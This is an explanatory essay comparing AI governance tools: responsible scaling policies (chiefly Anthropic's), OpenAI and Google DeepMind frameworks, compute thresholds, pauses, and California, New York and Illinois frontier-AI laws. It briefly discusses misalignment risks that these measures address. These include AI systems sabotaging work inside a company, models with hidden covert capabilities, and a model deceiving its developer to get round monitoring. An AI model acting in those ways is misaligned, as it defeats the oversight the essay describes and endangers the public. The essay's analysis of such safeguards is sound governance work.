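# Responsible scaling policies compared with legal limits, compute governance and pauses

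## What the governance tools are and what a guarantee requires

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is an AI company's published commitment to strengthen its safeguards, and sometimes to halt, if its models reach certain capabilities. For example, the company promises stronger filters against misuse and better protection against theft if tests suggest that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. These policies are voluntary and concern frontier developers, the handful of companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. They are one of four ways of governing such models. The other three are legal duties and limits on release, control of the computing power used for AI, and a slowdown or halt under a rule that applies to all developers.

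Anthropic, the US developer of Claude, published its responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first company to issue such a policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish similar documents (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite.

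### Four families of tool

Company policies consist largely of if-then commitments, under which the company takes a stated step if a model reaches a stated ability. The condition is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which new duties begin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. The step is usually a safeguard, such as a misuse filter or restricted access. If the step is to stop, the commitment is a conditional pause rule. The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that Bengio and colleagues tabulate has such a rule. When a model reaches the level that OpenAI calls Critical, the company halts further development until its safeguards and security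 controls meet the standard for that level.

Laws can include much of the same content and attach penalties to it. Early laws mainly require developers to disclose their safety practices and serious incidents. A more demanding law would set a deployment threshold, a condition that a developer must meet before releasing or using a model. Some companies set their own thresholds. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, for instance, rules out releasing a model that Meta places at its "high" risk level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a legal threshold. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called existing transparency legislation insufficient and wanted releases blocked or reversed where models fall short of high safety standards.

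Compute governance monitors or limits AI development through the chips and computing power it requires. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and a compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, as *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) notes. That threshold only determines which models are subject to a set of duties. Other proposals would cap training compute, with the cap backed by chip registries and a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the international proposals depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, including on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of what a training run did.

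A slowdown or halt under a common rule controls the pace of development itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a jurisdiction, which may be one country or the whole world. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for improving capabilities slowly enough that risk prevention can keep up, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Unlike a conditional pause, a permanent ban would stay in force even if a developer built better safeguards.

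### Where each tool acts in a model's life

Developing a frontier model starts with acquiring chips, because training needs large numbers of specialised processors. Compute governance is almost the only tool that applies at this stage. A state can restrict the sale of chips, register them or inspect the data centres that house them.

The next stage is training, which starts with a long phase called pre-training that builds a model's general abilities from large amounts of data. Later phases refine those abilities. Regulators can impose duties at this stage based on how many FLOP a training run uses. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a developer once it starts a training run meant to use at least 10²⁶ FLOP, if it has also spent $100 million on training in the past year.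 A slowdown can also postpone a training run. A single company can postpone its own run too, but this doesn't bind other developers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human values.

Company policies apply mainly at the testing stage, because developers usually need a model to test before they can tell whether it has reached a capability threshold. They commonly evaluate the model's dangerous abilities, apply safeguards, and then analyse the remaining risk. This analysis may take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A law can make these tests compulsory or assign them to government testers.

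The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's use of the model for its own work, often before any public release. A rule that takes effect only at release misses this stage. ARI cites evidence that models in internal use can reach dangerous thresholds before any of them is publicly available, so its blueprint counts internal use as deployment. Anthropic's RSP partly covers this stage by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic's separate document for compliance with SB 53 may cover less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that this document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

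Deployment thresholds apply at release, which is also when a government would block a model or order its recall. At this stage too, a company can hold back on its own initiative. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November 2026, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

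The remaining possibility is that someone steals or copies the model. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the owner's filters and monitoring. Policies and laws can require developers to protect the weights. After a theft, the developer's policy no longer applies to the copy, and a state can enforce a law only if it can find the holder. Chip controls still have some effect, because the thief needs hardware to run the model on a large scale.

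### The five parts of a guarantee

A rule supports a guarantee only if it specifies five things: what triggers it, whom it binds, who decides whether a model has met the trigger, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that company frameworks cover part of this by specifying who does what and who verifies it.

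The trigger has to be definite enough for an outsider to recognise. In August 2026 ARI wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. A government that acts this way may well stop a dangerous model, but nobody can rely on it to do so, because nobody can say in advance which models it will stop.

A company policy binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity about Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, points out that Anthropic always had this power. Anthropic had also always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Such an escape clause is not necessarily a defect, but a reader who overlooks it will think the company promised more than it did.

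Who decides whether a threshold has been reached matters most when the threshold is vague. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that relies on the technology site Gizmodo, describes one of Anthropic's thresholds, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress by AI itself, which the company defines roughly as a doubling of the expected rate. According to the report, Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing of 2 November 2026 that it might be approaching this threshold, and in the updated filing of 10 November it treated the threshold as reached. The report adds that the change did not necessarily reflect a recent technical discovery. Anthropic had reassessed the outlook, and nobody outside the company had to agree. The company chose caution in this case, but the same discretion would have allowed it to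 wait.

Checking compliance requires facts that may be available only to the developer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article in the Tech Trenches newsletter, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the postponed pre-training, and nobody outside will see the day it starts. The author still believes that something moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law therefore provides some of the assurance that the safety policy lacks.

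Most company policies are weakest on the consequences for breaking them. *The Human Utility Factor* describes internal review boards as their sole enforcement mechanism. That is not quite true of Anthropic, whose policy also provides for outside reviewers, but they can only publish criticism and cannot stop a release. The table compares Anthropic's policy with a federal law that ARI has proposed but Congress has not enacted.

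| Part of the guarantee | Anthropic's RSP, version 3.4 | ARI's proposed federal law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Capability thresholds that Anthropic defines | Thresholds in each developer's framework, subject to federal minimum standards |
| Who is bound | Anthropic | Every developer above the compute and spending thresholds |
| Who judges the trigger | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The developer, with government teams testing models against the same thresholds |
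| Who checks compliance | An outside reviewer of procedure, about once a year; outside reviewers of some risk reports | Government examiners, perhaps later with accredited private verifiers |
| What follows a breach | Internal investigation, corrective action and, in serious cases, notice to the board | Government penalties; in emergencies, an order to halt or recall, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government goes to court |

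A rule can be strong in one part and very weak in another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework built around a compulsory pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. The duty to submit is firm, and CAISI is independent of the companies. But a developer could comply in full and still release a model that failed, because CAISI could not block deployment whatever it found. The developer could also release the model if CAISI had not finished by a deadline, so the rule's strength would depend on how many staff CAISI had and how fast they worked.

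### Claims about a procedure, a model and the world

People who say a policy "keeps AI safe" may mean that a company will follow its procedure, that a particular model is safe enough, or that the world's total risk stays low. Excellent evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unsupported.

Claims about procedure are the easiest to check. Anthropic's yearly outside review tests whether the company followed the main steps in its policy, with a stated focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A perfect result would show that the required reports appeared and the right people approved them, but not that the approvals were wise. ARI's blueprint makes a similar distinction between compliance assurance and adequacy assurance. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its published framework, and government could delegate that work to private examiners.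 Adequacy assurance determines whether the framework is good enough to meet federal standards. ARI argues that government should never delegate this decision because it shapes public policy.

A claim that a model is safe enough needs evidence about the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, makes eight claims in its section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The same section lists ways the argument could fail, including that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. A company can follow its procedure fully and still be wrong about such a premise. It can also write a report that meets the formal requirements without serving their purpose, a worry that thezvi raises in *On Dario's Second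 Pacing the Frontier Essay* about any legal duty to produce risk assessments.

The world's total risk depends on every developer. As an illustration, suppose five developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. If one developer cuts its risk to zero and nothing else changes, the total falls only to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. Anthropic said it rewrote its responsible scaling policy in 2026 because of this dependence on others. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

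Because each developer contributes only part of the total risk, it can argue from marginal risk, the risk its model adds given the other models already available. Anthropic's policy allows such arguments, but requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when they play a major role in a decision to proceed. The company also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. Anthropic could therefore follow its procedure exactly, publish an honest report that a model is dangerous, and release the model on the grounds that similar ones are already in use. To keep the total risk low, a rule would have to bind every developer able to build a comparable model, including those in other countries, and also address stolen copies.

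## The case for company policies triggered by capabilities

In September 2023, METR (then called ARC Evals), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the general form of these policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, it asked each developer to state which abilities it could handle with its existing protections, how it would notice abilities beyond that limit, and what it would do if better protections were not ready. Anthropic published its first policy the same month. A company could adopt such a policy without waiting for a law or for agreement about how dangerous AI would become.

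### How such a policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. It was in force from May 2025 until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026.

The procedure starts with a named threat. Version 2.2 had two: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and AI that automates AI research. Anthropic chose them after commissioning research and consulting experts and forecasters. It promised to keep assessing cyber attacks but set no threshold for them. It left out highly persuasive AI because it thought that ability was too poorly understood.

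Each threat then needs a threshold. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, covered help for people with basic technical training. To assess it, Anthropic would compare what these people could achieve with the full model and with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, covered help for state programmes. A model would reach it if it enabled people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed weapons team.

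A model would reach the lower research threshold once it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. The higher threshold was a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used for training grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of progress in one would be 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The factor of 3 was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true factor were 2, the threshold would fall to about 550-fold.

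Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. A model met that standard if it had four times the effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and twice the efficiency would qualify. A model also met the standard after six months, because developers keep finding better ways to prompt, fine-tune and equip an existing model, and Anthropic had no metric for those gains.

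The full assessment required Anthropic to map the ways someone could cause the harm, run tests strong enough to show that the model lacked the necessary skills, try hard to draw those skills out, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next round. Testers used versions without safety training because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still know a great deal about them, and someone who stole it could remove the refusals.

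Because tests happen at intervals, the policy needs a margin. Anthropic had to show that a model was well below the threshold, allowing for improvements that outsiders could make after the test. The first version of the policy used a sixfold buffer in effective compute and required tests at every fourfold rise, which left some room even just before the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation could not yet justify a precise number. It kept the rule that if it could not show a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that they were necessary.

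The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. Each level had a deployment standard to prevent misuse by people with access to the model and a security standard to prevent theft of its weights. ASL-2 was the baseline. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, Anthropic needed several layers of defence against misuse, expert attackers to test them, continuous monitoring and a way to fix breaches quickly. The ASL-3 security standard had to protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not have to stop states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic expected this security to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees.

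Separating the standards let Anthropic match the safeguard to the threat. CBRN-3 required both halves of ASL-3, security and deployment, because an attacker might either trick the public product or use a stolen copy. The lower research threshold required the security half and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic thought the main danger at that threshold was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which filters on public use would do little to prevent. Anthropic could also continue training a model with only the security half in place, because a model that nobody outside the company can use can still be stolen.

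Finally, the company records its decision. At Anthropic, staff wrote a Capability Report on the tests and, where necessary, a Safeguards Report on the protections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, made the decision and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic published summaries and promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2. If the safeguards were late, the company could use temporary substitutes that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training, depending on which standard it had missed.

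### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind set their levels

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it could open new routes to such harm. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a Critical model might enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

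A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The earlier deadline makes sense if a sufficiently capable model could cause harm before release, through theft, misuse by staff or its own actions.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. To set its thresholds, called critical capability levels, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum ability each would require. It then runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels. Under the first version, the company aimed to test models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. This allowed a larger increase in compute between tests than Anthropic's later rule, but less time.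 The third version added a level for harmful manipulation and extended safety-case reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main threats with thresholds | CBRN weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI self-improvement | CBRN weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
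| Required before release | ASL-3 deployment standard at CBRN-3 | Safeguards at High | Reviewed safety case once a model reaches a critical level |
| Required earlier | ASL-3 security standard before further training at a comparable level | Safeguards during development at Critical | Safety case before large-scale internal use at some research levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

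The three designs are similar enough that one company's description of a model's risk can be roughly translated into another's terms. The most important difference may be which threats they cover. Anthropic's policy still had no threshold for cyber attacks in July 2026, so a model could become very capable at hacking without crossing any threshold, unless that skill also contributed to one of the listed threats.

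### What Anthropic's current policy adds

Versions 3.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy keep capability thresholds but no longer attach a fixed list of controls to future thresholds. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, so it now specifies the kind of argument a developer should make about a model's risk and leaves open how the developer achieves safety.

For each threshold, a table in the policy lists Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ greatly on automated research. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and better internal attempts to break its own filters. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong case that nobody could use the model to cause a catastrophe, not even a state-backed team with stolen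 weights or the developer's own chief executive. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security near SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research institute RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's column therefore consists mostly of work it will do, while the other column describes a result. A company could complete all of that work without reaching the result. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi concludes that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, anything less is insufficient by Anthropic's own account. He calls the new document a plan of action. Anthropic answers that it cannot promise a result that also depends on its rivals.

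The plans appear in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments, but that it will grade its progress openly and try not to weaken goals just because it has missed them. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September on its biological weapons filters. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly missed it, which makes it more useful than a general promise to improve, although Anthropic itself chose the goal,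 ran the comparison and declared the result.

Risk Reports, published every three to six months, replace the older reports on individual thresholds. They describe the threats, the evidence about each model and the protections in place. They must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks, an explanation that version 2.2 did not require. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and Anthropic must disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

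In the August 2026 report, Anthropic claims that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, the training the models received, and direct assessment of their alignment. Two of these four on their own support only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they are reasonably independent. If one mistaken belief about how to detect misalignment affected all four, the combined evidence would be much weaker than it looks. The report also includes Claude's review of this risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review seems unlikely to count as an independent check.

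Outside review is the most promising addition but also the least settled, and Anthropic calls it an experiment. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewer and can request a review itself. Unless the Trust requests one, a full review is required only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits so much that an outsider could not judge the conclusion.

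One such review is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with private access could therefore disagree in public about something important, but METR could not show readers why it disagreed. Its accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable given the subject, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

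The wording of the compulsory review rule also leaves it unclear whether a company-wide determination triggers a review. The duty to commission one applies to reports that cover a model that has crossed the threshold, but when Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met in November 2026, it was judging its overall progress rather than a particular model. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the declaration, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true.

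### Why supporters favour if-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a researcher and philanthropist who later joined Anthropic, made the fullest case for these policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argues that people can agree on what to do about a dangerous model without agreeing on whether or when one will appear.

Suppose one executive thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that models will soon help amateurs make biological weapons, and another puts it at 5 per cent. They would disagree about whether to spend $100 million on safeguards now. If they agree to spend it only when tests show that models can give this help, the first expects to pay $80 million on average and the second $5 million. The first gets protection in the case that worries him, and the second thinks he has given up little. The company also avoids slowing its work over a danger that never arrives.

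The agreement is weaker than it looks, however. The optimist has made a commitment he doesn't expect to have to keep, so his agreement is little evidence of what he will do if the time comes. The two also have to agree on a test, and people who disagree about the danger may well disagree about what a test result means. Karnofsky's argument is strongest where a threat is concrete and the evidence is fairly direct, as with practical help in making a known pathogen. When the threshold is a doubling in the pace of research, people who disagreed about forecasts tend to disagree about how to measure the change.

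Karnofsky also argued for starting early with imperfect commitments. Standards in other industries often took many years to develop, and there might not be that much time for AI. Companies could publish a rough version, find out what was unworkable and revise it. For example, according to its changelog, Anthropic originally had to repeat its assessments after three months of accumulated improvements. It found that this pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness, so it changed the interval to six months. A legislature would have had trouble foreseeing that problem, and perhaps more trouble fixing it quickly.

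Anthropic issued four updates to its responsible scaling policy between the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026 and July. Some strengthened the policy, such as the April update that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its power over outside reviewers. But a rule that changes every few weeks is hard for outsiders to rely on, even if each change is sensible.

Karnofsky has also changed his position. He advocated the 2026 rewrite and, according to Zvi, now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. This weakens the case for expecting one company to bind itself to detailed safeguards years ahead, but it doesn't refute his general argument for if-then commitments, because a law could contain them too.

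In *Thoughts on Responsible Scaling Policies and Regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who founded METR's parent organisation, supported voluntary company policies because he thought they made good regulation more likely. A published policy gives outsiders something definite to criticise and shows legislators which procedures a company can carry out. He would have had significant reservations if he had believed that company policies would make regulation harder. He wrote that they were no substitute for regulation, because some developers would not adopt them, oversight would be inadequate, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer.

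So far the evidence mostly supports him. GovAI writes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But the early laws most readily adopted the duty to write and publish a framework, and contain much less about which abilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's own review of its policy's first two years, as Zvi summarises it, was similarly mixed. The policy had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged other companies to write frameworks, but it had not produced a consensus about how risky particular models were, and government action had been slow.

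### Campos's objection: risk management without a stated tolerance

Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, criticised the whole design in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). In established risk management, including the international standard ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm and reduces the risks that exceed the limit. Campos argued that Anthropic's policy skipped the first step. It specified which abilities would trigger which safeguards, but not what probability of catastrophe was acceptable or how improbable a risk had to be to count as unlikely. Without a defined limit, he argued, passing the tests could not show that a model was safe enough. He also thought Anthropic had not justified calling the policy "responsible".

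Later versions partly address Campos's criticism. From October 2024 Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far from each threshold, and version 2.2 required a compelling argument that it had not overlooked a threat carrying substantial risk. Anthropic now also assesses the risk that remains after safeguards in its Risk Reports. Campos's central complaint still applies, though. In version 2.2 Anthropic promised to keep risks at "acceptable levels", and the industry recommendations in version 3.4 aim to keep them "reliably low", but neither gives a number. Under the current policy Anthropic also considers whether the benefits justify the risks, so the amount of risk it accepts could rise with the benefits it expects.

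The best defence of capability thresholds is that testers can investigate whether a model has reached one, while a numerical limit on risk would be very hard to use. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider risk thresholds more principled, because these state directly how much risk is too much, but also much harder to evaluate reliably. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year that its model leads to an additional catastrophic attack, and suppose 50 groups a year would attempt one. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than 0.0001 ÷ 50, or two in a million. No experiment with volunteers could detect a difference that small. The company would have to rely on estimates of how many groups would try, how competent they are and where they usually fail, and these could easily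 be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of threshold. A company should define the risk it will tolerate, use that to choose its capability thresholds, and then base most of its decisions on the capability thresholds. The compromise is persuasive, and it concedes much to Campos. A company that chooses a capability threshold without stating a tolerance has still accepted some risk, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is one in a hundred or one in a million. If the company published its estimate, critics could at least dispute the assumptions, such as the 50 groups in the example.

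Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately choose the number, since the public bears much of the risk. Similarly, Anthropic says its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make safety arguments and which arguments were adequate.

### What a policy can guarantee on paper

Version 2.2 had definite conditions for when a full assessment was due, the fourfold rise and the six-month limit, although Anthropic measured the rise itself. Whether a model could "significantly help" an amateur was a matter of judgement, but doubt counted against releasing it under ASL-2 safeguards. Under the industry recommendations in version 3.4, developers are similarly expected to make the case for safety. However, Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to meet that standard, so failing to make the case no longer leads automatically to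 a restriction.

A responsible scaling policy binds only the company that adopts it, though the company can apply its rules in its dealings with others. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would meet the ASL-3 standards even when a partner ran them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer reviewed major contracts. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

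The same two executives still make the judgements. They also decide what unclear wording means, which gives them considerable power over a policy that relies on terms such as "significantly" and "strong argument". They cannot formally change the text alone, because the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

The checks on Anthropic have become somewhat stronger. Employees can report violations anonymously, and hundreds of them can now compare the full Risk Report with the public version. An outside reviewer may publish disagreements, subject to confidentiality. The employees and the reviewer all depend on access that Anthropic provides.

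The current policy sets weaker consequences for falling short. Under version 2.2, if neither the required safeguards nor adequate substitutes were available, Anthropic would replace the model with a less capable one or delete its weights, which are actions an outsider could recognise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to either keeping its protections in line with what a Risk Report describes or tracking and reporting noteworthy deviations. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The public will generally learn of a deviation in the next Risk Report, which may be up to six months away.

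## The case for legal duties and limits on release

Unlike a company policy, a statute binds developers that would not have made commitments voluntarily. Developers can lobby against a statute but cannot rewrite it themselves, and a court can penalize them for breaching it.

California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025 with reluctant developers in mind. In the statute, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some do not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

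A common rule also makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage. If one developer spends $50 million on safeguards and its rivals spend nothing, it has $50 million less to compete with. If the law makes all of them spend the money, none gains an advantage by skipping the safeguards. This works only for developers subject to the law, and only if the law requires the safeguards, which most existing laws don't.

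### Four strengths of duty

The lightest duty is to publish a safety policy and follow it. The company chooses the policy's content, so the state can act if the company breaks the policy but not if the policy is weak.

A duty to report incidents gives the authorities facts that a company might prefer to keep private. It applies only after something has gone wrong, and what it covers depends on how the law defines an incident.

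An audit can reveal problems earlier, because an outsider examines the company's records whether or not there has been an incident. The auditor can judge only what the audit covers, which may be compliance alone or, in ARI's terms, adequacy as well.

Requiring permission before release is much stronger because it reverses the burden of proof. Under the other duties, a developer may release a model unless someone shows that the developer has broken a rule. If it needs permission, it must wait until an authority is satisfied. This also delays harmless models. If a review takes 60 days and one model in 20 is dangerous, the public waits 60 days for each of 19 harmless models so that the authority can stop the other one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the dangerous model would do and how reliably reviewers could identify it.

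### What the state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, since the leading developers operate in all three states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, each law covers any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, including developers based elsewhere.

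All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the main ones fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

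Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document much like a responsible scaling policy. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must send summaries of any assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these remain confidential.

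A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A criminal group could copy a frontier model, and the developer would not have to report it under that provision until someone was hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without an injury, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher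 catastrophic risk. According to a later analysis from the California Legislature, amendments had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act keeps California's definition of an incident but shortens the deadline for reporting one to 72 hours. It also requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while SB 53 requires a description only of how it "approaches" them. That wording might help a prosecutor faced with a vague framework. New York's more important addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules and consider further reporting requirements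 without another statute.

Illinois went further in July 2026, when it enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, must have no financial interest in the developer, and must not be paid according to the result. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

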